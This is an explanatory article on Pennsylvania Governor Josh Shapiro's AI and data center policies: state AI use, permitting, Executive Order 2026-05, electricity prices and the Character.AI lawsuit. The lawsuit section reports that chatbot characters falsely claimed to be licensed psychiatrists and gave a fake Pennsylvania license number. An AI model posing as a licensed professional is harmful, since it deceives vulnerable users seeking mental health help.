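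By April 2026, more than 3,000 employees in 35 agencies were using generative AI, about 4% of the nearly 80,000 people Shapiro counts as the state workforce. In August 2026, 721 employees had ChatGPT Enterprise, the product the state had tested, at $25 a month each, or about $216,000 a year. Most other AI users had tools that cost the state nothing extra. Pennsylvania started earlier but has moved more cautiously than Massachusetts, which announced in February 2026 that it would offer ChatGPT to all 40,000 employees of its executive branch.

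Some of the state's other AI systems do narrower jobs. Since October 2025, the Department of Human Services has used AI to check documents uploaded with benefits applications. The system scanned nearly 400,000 documents in about six months and flagged about 30% as blurry, irrelevant or otherwise faulty, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Expands Safe and Responsible AI Across State Government*. Applicants can then replace a faulty document before a caseworker spends time on it. The chatbots for unemployment benefits choose from answers approved by staff and pass anything else to a person, which prevents them from inventing answers, though they can still choose the wrong one.

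The state's main safeguard for generative AI is human review. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, asked in The Philadelphia Inquirer whether the reviewers get enough training to catch subtle errors. She also doubted that any politician would enjoy admitting that an AI program had failed and should end.

### AI as economic policy

Shapiro also wanted AI companies to invest in Pennsylvania. At the first AI Horizons Summit, in 2024, he helped launch a partnership between the chipmaker Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh, with a research center at each university. At the second summit, the bank BNY and Carnegie Mellon announced a $10 million AI laboratory. Both were small compared with what companies planned to spend on data centers.

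Large building projects need permits from several agencies, and delays cost developers money. On November 19, 2024, Shapiro signed the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Executive Order 2024-04* (2024), which created the PA Permit Fast Track Program, modeled on a federal program for major infrastructure. Fast Track covers a whole project, whereas PAyback sets a deadline for each permit. K&L Gates' *Governor Shapiro Fast Tracks Critical Infrastructure Project Permitting* (2024) explained that a state office coordinates the agencies' reviews and posts progress on a public dashboard. Projects still had to meet the same environmental standards. One of the first three was Project Hazelnut, a technology campus in Luzerne County with a promised 900 permanent jobs. Data centers remained eligible until Shapiro removed them from the program in 2026.

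In June 2025 Shapiro announced that Amazon would spend at least $20 billion on data center campuses in Pennsylvania, the largest private investment in the state's history. The campuses would create over 1,200 jobs, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Under Governor Shapiro’s Leadership, Pennsylvania is Leading the Nation in AI Readiness*. Data centers employ many people during construction but few afterward, so Amazon would spend roughly $16 million for each permanent job. By September the administration claimed $25.6 billion in private investment and 12,400 new jobs since Shapiro took office. If those totals include Amazon, as they seem to, the company accounts for more than three-quarters of the money and about a tenth of the jobs.

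Shapiro called Fast Track "a big reason we were able to get this done," the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania reported that month. The program may have helped, but Amazon had other reasons to come. In March 2024, eight months before the program existed, Amazon bought a data center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant, one of the two sites in the plan. Pennsylvania already exempted data center equipment from sales tax.

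The next month Shapiro joined President Trump at an energy and AI summit that Senator Dave McCormick, a Republican, had organized at Carnegie Mellon. Companies there announced more than $90 billion in data center, power and related projects for Pennsylvania, some of which they had already made public. Shapiro had often criticized Trump and had sued his administration, but both men wanted more data centers and more power plants to run them.

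Environmental groups objected to that combination, and some protested at the summit. They argued that data centers would keep the state dependent on natural gas, pollute the air near new power plants, use large amounts of water and raise household electricity bills. Their clearest example was Homer City, where developers planned to replace a closed coal plant with a gas plant of about 4.5 gigawatts, mainly for data centers. They also feared that faster permitting would give residents less time to examine projects. Shapiro answered that the state needed more energy of every kind. Early in 2025 he had proposed energy bills that included a state program to charge power plants for carbon emissions and a requirement to use more clean power.

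The legislature did not pass that package. In November 2025, to end the budget impasse, Shapiro signed a bill withdrawing Pennsylvania from the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a multistate carbon program he had doubted since his 2022 campaign. He said Republicans had used the program as an excuse to avoid talks on energy. Environmental groups replied that he had given up the state's main plan for limiting power plant emissions just as data centers were driving up demand for gas. The withdrawal had no immediate effect, because a court had blocked the program before any Pennsylvania plant paid for its emissions, but it left the state without a carbon price or a program to replace the initiative.

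## Why did he move toward regulating AI and data centers in 2026?

On February 3, 2026, less than three months after taking Pennsylvania out of the carbon program, Shapiro gave his annual budget address to the General Assembly (*Governor Shapiro's 2026-27 Budget Address as Prepared for Delivery*). He still praised Amazon's $20 billion plan and spoke of a "battle for AI supremacy" with China. But he also asked for laws on companion bots, which are chatbots that play a character or act as a friend, and announced standards for data center developers. In *AI champion Josh Shapiro leans on tech industry to bear energy costs*, Behr (2026) noticed that his views had become sharper at the start of a campaign year.

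### Four proposals on companion bots

Shapiro told legislators that lonely children may find it easier to ask a bot for advice than to ask a friend or parent, and that some bots claim to be real people. He asked for four laws. The first would require age verification and parental consent. The second would require companies to detect when a child mentions self-harm or violence against others and direct the child to "the appropriate authorities." The third would require companies to remind users periodically that they are not talking to a human. The fourth would prohibit chatbots from producing sexually explicit or violent content featuring children.

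Each chamber took up its own bill on the subject. On March 17 the Senate voted 49–1 for Senate Bill 1090, which would set age restrictions and other safeguards, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Reacts to Pa. Senate’s Passage of Legislation* (2026). City & State Pennsylvania (2026) reported that the bill would also connect users who show signs of self-harm with crisis services.

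The House passed a separate bill on September 28 by 133 to 70, with 30 Republicans joining all 103 Democrats. It would let the attorney general seek fines of up to $100,000 per day for each violation. Jason Ortitay, the senior Republican on the committee that handled it, objected that companies would have to "collect more information on everyone" to identify children, and would then hold a record of which users were children, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026). His objection applies equally to Shapiro's first proposal, because a company can hardly identify children without checking adults too.

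In late October Shapiro signed House Bill 2474. It requires people already required by law to report child abuse to also report all child sexual abuse material they learn of, including AI-generated images and material that a minor produced, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pennsylvania law expands protections against AI abuse, hazing* (2026). Unlike Shapiro's fourth proposal, the law does not restrict chatbots themselves.

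### The suit against Character.AI

Shapiro acted against bots that pose as doctors without waiting for new laws. After the address, the Department of State, which licenses doctors and other professionals in Pennsylvania, set up a complaint form, a hotline and an email address for reporting them. It also formed a 12-member task force to judge whether companion bots are practicing a profession without a license and whether licensed professionals are misusing such bots in their work.

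On May 1 the department sued Character Technologies, whose service, Character.AI, lets users chat with characters or create their own. More than 20 million people a month used it. Investigators found characters that claimed to be licensed medical professionals, including psychiatrists, and offered to discuss users' mental health symptoms. One falsely claimed a Pennsylvania license and gave an invalid license number, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*. The administration called the suit the first enforcement action of its kind that a governor had announced.

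The department relied on the Medical Practice Act, which forbids unlicensed people and entities from posing as licensed medical professionals. Under that theory, the state need not prove that a bot gave bad advice or hurt anyone, because the false claim to a license is itself the violation. The choice of law also reflects Shapiro's change of office. As attorney general, he had sued technology companies under the consumer protection law, but Dave Sunday, a Republican, now had the power to bring those cases, while the licensing agency answered to Shapiro. He and Sunday did cooperate on the issue, holding a joint discussion with parents, students and experts in March.

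The least certain part of the state's theory is who made the false claim. A bot is neither a person nor a legal entity, so the state has to attribute the bot's words to the company. The company could answer that users write the characters and that the characters are fictional. The fake license number might help the state if the company's model, rather than the character's creator, made it up.

The state asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order to stop the conduct while the case continues. Character.AI then announced its bankruptcy on October 12. In early December the company said a buyer had won its platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval, and the service would keep running. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers, so the state could probably still pursue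 its injunction. It may have to add the new owner to the case, since an order against a company that no longer runs the service would achieve little.

### From an offer to a condition

In February, Shapiro presented the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) standards, which would offer faster permits and tax credits to developers who met certain conditions. Developers would have to supply their own power or pay for all the new generation they needed. They would also have to deal openly with local residents, hire and train local workers, and meet high environmental standards, especially on water. Developers who declined would not get those benefits but would face no new obstacles.

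His administration published detailed standards on May 27, and in June the House passed a bill to write them into law, according to *Three data center bills headed to state Senate* (Observer-Reporter, 2026). The bill went no further. By late October, only one measure regulating data centers had reached Shapiro's desk that year, according to *Bipartisan bills set to fail as PA legislature wraps its session* (Caruso, Huangpu and White, 2026). That measure, part of the July budget deal, requires data centers using more than 10 megawatts to disclose their energy and water use. The budget law also gives state regulators more insight into how PJM Interconnection, the regional electricity grid operator, forecasts demand (DiGangi, 2026, *Pennsylvania data centers face increased oversight under new law*).

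Shapiro blamed Senate Republican leaders, who he said had refused to act on data center protections. His criticism was fair about GRID, but the Senate had voted in June to repeal the sales tax exemption for data center equipment. The House had passed its own repeal, and the two chambers never agreed on a single bill.

### What Executive Order 2026-05 requires

On August 18 Shapiro made the bargain a condition for getting state permits on reasonable terms. *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026) covers new permit applications for data centers with a peak demand of more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average use of 20,000 homes. It directs the Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) to treat developers differently depending on whether they sign a consent order, a binding agreement with the DEP to follow the GRID Requirements.

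| | Developer signs a consent order | Developer does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| DEP starts its review | As applications arrive | After all local approvals and any water authorizations |
| DEP issues permits | One by one, after all local approvals | Only after reviewing every application for the project |
| State programs that guarantee permit deadlines | Apply once local approvals are in | Do not apply |

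Every large project therefore needs its municipality's approval before it can get a state permit, but no developer has to sign a consent order. The administration's announcement, *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026), obscured this by stating that DEP would evaluate applications "only if" developers had committed to GRID and won local approval. Under the order itself, a developer who refuses GRID can still build but will probably wait much longer.

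Developers also have a financial reason to sign, because the order makes compliance with GRID a condition of the sales tax exemption for new applicants. The Department of Revenue now requires a signed consent order from each of them. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers* (2026) points out that this rule has no 25-megawatt threshold. It may therefore apply to smaller projects too.

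The state's template for a consent order requires developers to build, bring or buy enough new generating capacity to cover their peak demand, and to pay for the grid upgrades their projects cause. At least 10% of their electricity must come from sources the template defines as clean and firm from 2027, rising to 32% from 2035, though they can make a payment instead. They must also create 50 permanent jobs that pay at least 125% of the statewide average wage. The template proposes penalties of $25,000 to $100,000 per megawatt per day for breaking the main energy promises, or $2.5 million to $10 million a day for a 100-megawatt data center. Those amounts are negotiable for each project.

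Other parts of the order took effect without any developer's agreement. Shapiro removed every data center from the Permit Fast Track Program, including projects already in it. He also barred agencies under his control from using nondisclosure agreements for data center projects. Local officials can still sign them. A Republican senator, Tracy Pennycuick, had introduced a bill to ban these agreements for public officials generally, but the Senate never brought it to a final vote.

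The order's electricity provisions mostly require the governor's Special Counsel for Energy Affordability to urge the Public Utility Commission, which regulates utilities, to adopt new rules. One would make utilities cut power to data centers before other customers in an emergency, unless a data center has secured enough new capacity for all its demand. Others would charge data centers for their connections to the grid and for special PJM auctions to secure new power plants. Developers who sign consent orders accept many of these costs by contract, but Shapiro needs the commission to act to impose them on other developers. DEP must also recommend any new regulations it thinks necessary, including on backup generators, and another agency must write nonbinding zoning advice for towns.

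### The PJM price cap

Shapiro justified the order partly by citing the rising price of electricity capacity. PJM, the grid operator for more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available in a future year. Customers cover these payments through their bills. When PJM forecasts more demand, the auction price tends to rise, even if some of the data centers in the forecast never open.

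The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in mid-2024 to $269.92 a year later. The next three auctions ended between $325 and $334, held down by a cap that Shapiro's administration had negotiated with federal approval. Before his February address, Shapiro had joined 12 other governors and the White House in demanding price controls from PJM, according to Behr. According to the order, the cap has saved consumers more than $30 billion. That figure depends on an estimate of how high prices would have gone without the cap, and most of the benefit probably went to people outside Pennsylvania because the cap covers the whole PJM market.

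The cap does not solve the shortage causing high prices. In the latest auction, PJM bought less capacity than its reliability standard requires, and a lower price gives companies less reason to build power plants. This is why Shapiro also wanted data centers to bring new supply.

The order attributes record prices "almost entirely" to demand from prospective data centers. But it also cites a calculation by PJM's independent market monitor that data centers accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of capacity charges over four auctions. Morgan Lewis lists other causes, including the closure of old power plants and delays in connecting new ones. Data centers were the largest source of expected growth in demand and a major cause of the price increase, but not the only one.

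### Supporters, lawyers and the charge of reversal

The order drew support from groups that often disagree about energy projects. Rob Bair, president of the state's building trades council, whose members build data centers, said GRID gave responsible developers a way to build. Dawone Robinson of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, called the order a strong start but said there was more to do. The association of township supervisors welcomed the priority given to local decisions. All three statements appeared in the governor's own announcement, so they are weak evidence of how widely people agreed.

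The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, warned the state against changing the rules "midstream," according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs wide-ranging executive order reining in data center development* (2026). The complaint has some force because, although the new permit process covers only new applications, a project already under way may need more permits, and projects in Fast Track lost their place immediately. The template, however, offers easier energy terms to projects that had already applied for a permit and signed a binding electricity or transmission agreement.

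Lawyers questioned whether parts of the order would survive in court. Reed Smith's *Pennsylvania governor signs executive order imposing new requirements on data center development* cited Supreme Court decisions requiring that a government's demands in exchange for a land-use permit relate to the project's effects and be roughly proportional to them. A developer could more easily challenge a payment toward general local priorities than a limit on generator noise. The state can reply that signing a consent order is optional, but a court might question how optional it is when refusing means long delays and losing a tax break.

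Reed Smith also questioned how the order fits with Pennsylvania's planning code, under which state agencies "shall consider and may rely upon" local plans when they review permits. The order goes further by making consistency with those plans a precondition. Some municipalities have no zoning, so it is unclear how a developer there would prove that a project has the required approvals.

How much the order will block is also uncertain. Aton and Marshall (2026) concluded in *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to limit new data centers* that it would effectively halt new projects that local officials oppose. Trent Cotney, a construction lawyer, told Construction Dive that he expected it to slow some projects but did not consider it a ban. Both can be right because the effect depends largely on what each town decides.

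Shapiro's Republican opponent, State Treasurer Stacy Garrity, wanted to pause all new data center development. She accused him of reversing course as public opinion shifted, according to Axios' *Shapiro puts new guardrails on Pa. data centers* (2026). Garrity had welcomed Amazon's investment the year before. Shapiro said residents' feedback "has shaped my perspective on this," in remarks collected in the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *ICYMI*. In May, he had visited Archbald, a borough facing several data center proposals. He also argued that the projects had changed, because many came from speculators with no secure power supply and no technology company ready to use the building.

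Public databases support part of that argument. They listed more than 100 proposed data centers in Pennsylvania, but only five had all the permits for their first phase. Still, his explanation is hard to separate from Garrity's, because the residents he listened to were also voters. In a national poll cited by WHYY, 61% of Americans opposed new data center construction, up 12 points in four months. Shapiro signed the order 11 weeks before the election. Presidential ambition may also have mattered. Axios described him as one of the first "White House hopefuls" to take a high-profile stand against data centers, and Behr had called him a likely contender for 2028.

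His position also changed more gradually than the word "reversal" suggests. In February he had already said the state should be selective about which projects it accepted. The change by August was in the penalty for refusing his terms.

### Federal rules and the November election

Shapiro wanted Washington to regulate AI as well. GZERO Media (2026) reported that in June he argued that Democrats should embrace the technology and demand stronger guardrails, and that the Trump administration had let technology companies set their own rules. He returned to the subject on September 17 at the AI Horizons Summit in Pittsburgh, saying "I do have real concerns," according to WPXI's *‘I do have real concerns’* (2026).

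At the summit, he called on the federal government to rein in AI development and said the United States should press China for "practical guardrails" to reduce the risk to the public, as Koscinski and Potter (2026) reported in *Shapiro calls on Trump to regulate artificial intelligence development*. In February he had spoken of China only as a rival to beat. The two positions are compatible, since rivals can agree on limits, but his emphasis had changed. He had no power to make an agreement with China himself. His own measures that year dealt with chatbots and data centers, and left regulation of how companies train and test frontier models to the federal government.

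Shapiro beat Garrity easily on November 3, and Democrats won control of both legislative chambers. The old legislature finished its work two weeks later, so any bill it had not passed must start again in January. The new legislature will face a projected deficit of more than $6 billion, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *State lawmakers end session with projected $6 billion-plus deficit* (2026).

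Altoona Mirror's *House energy chair drafts data center bill* (2026) reported that Elizabeth Fiedler, the Democrat who chairs the House energy committee, had begun drafting a bill in September to write parts of the August order into law. A statute would bind future governors, who could otherwise rescind the order. Democrats will also have to decide what to do about the sales tax exemption. Repealing it could help with the deficit, and both chambers have already voted for some form of repeal. But repeal would also remove one of the main rewards Shapiro now offers developers for accepting his terms.
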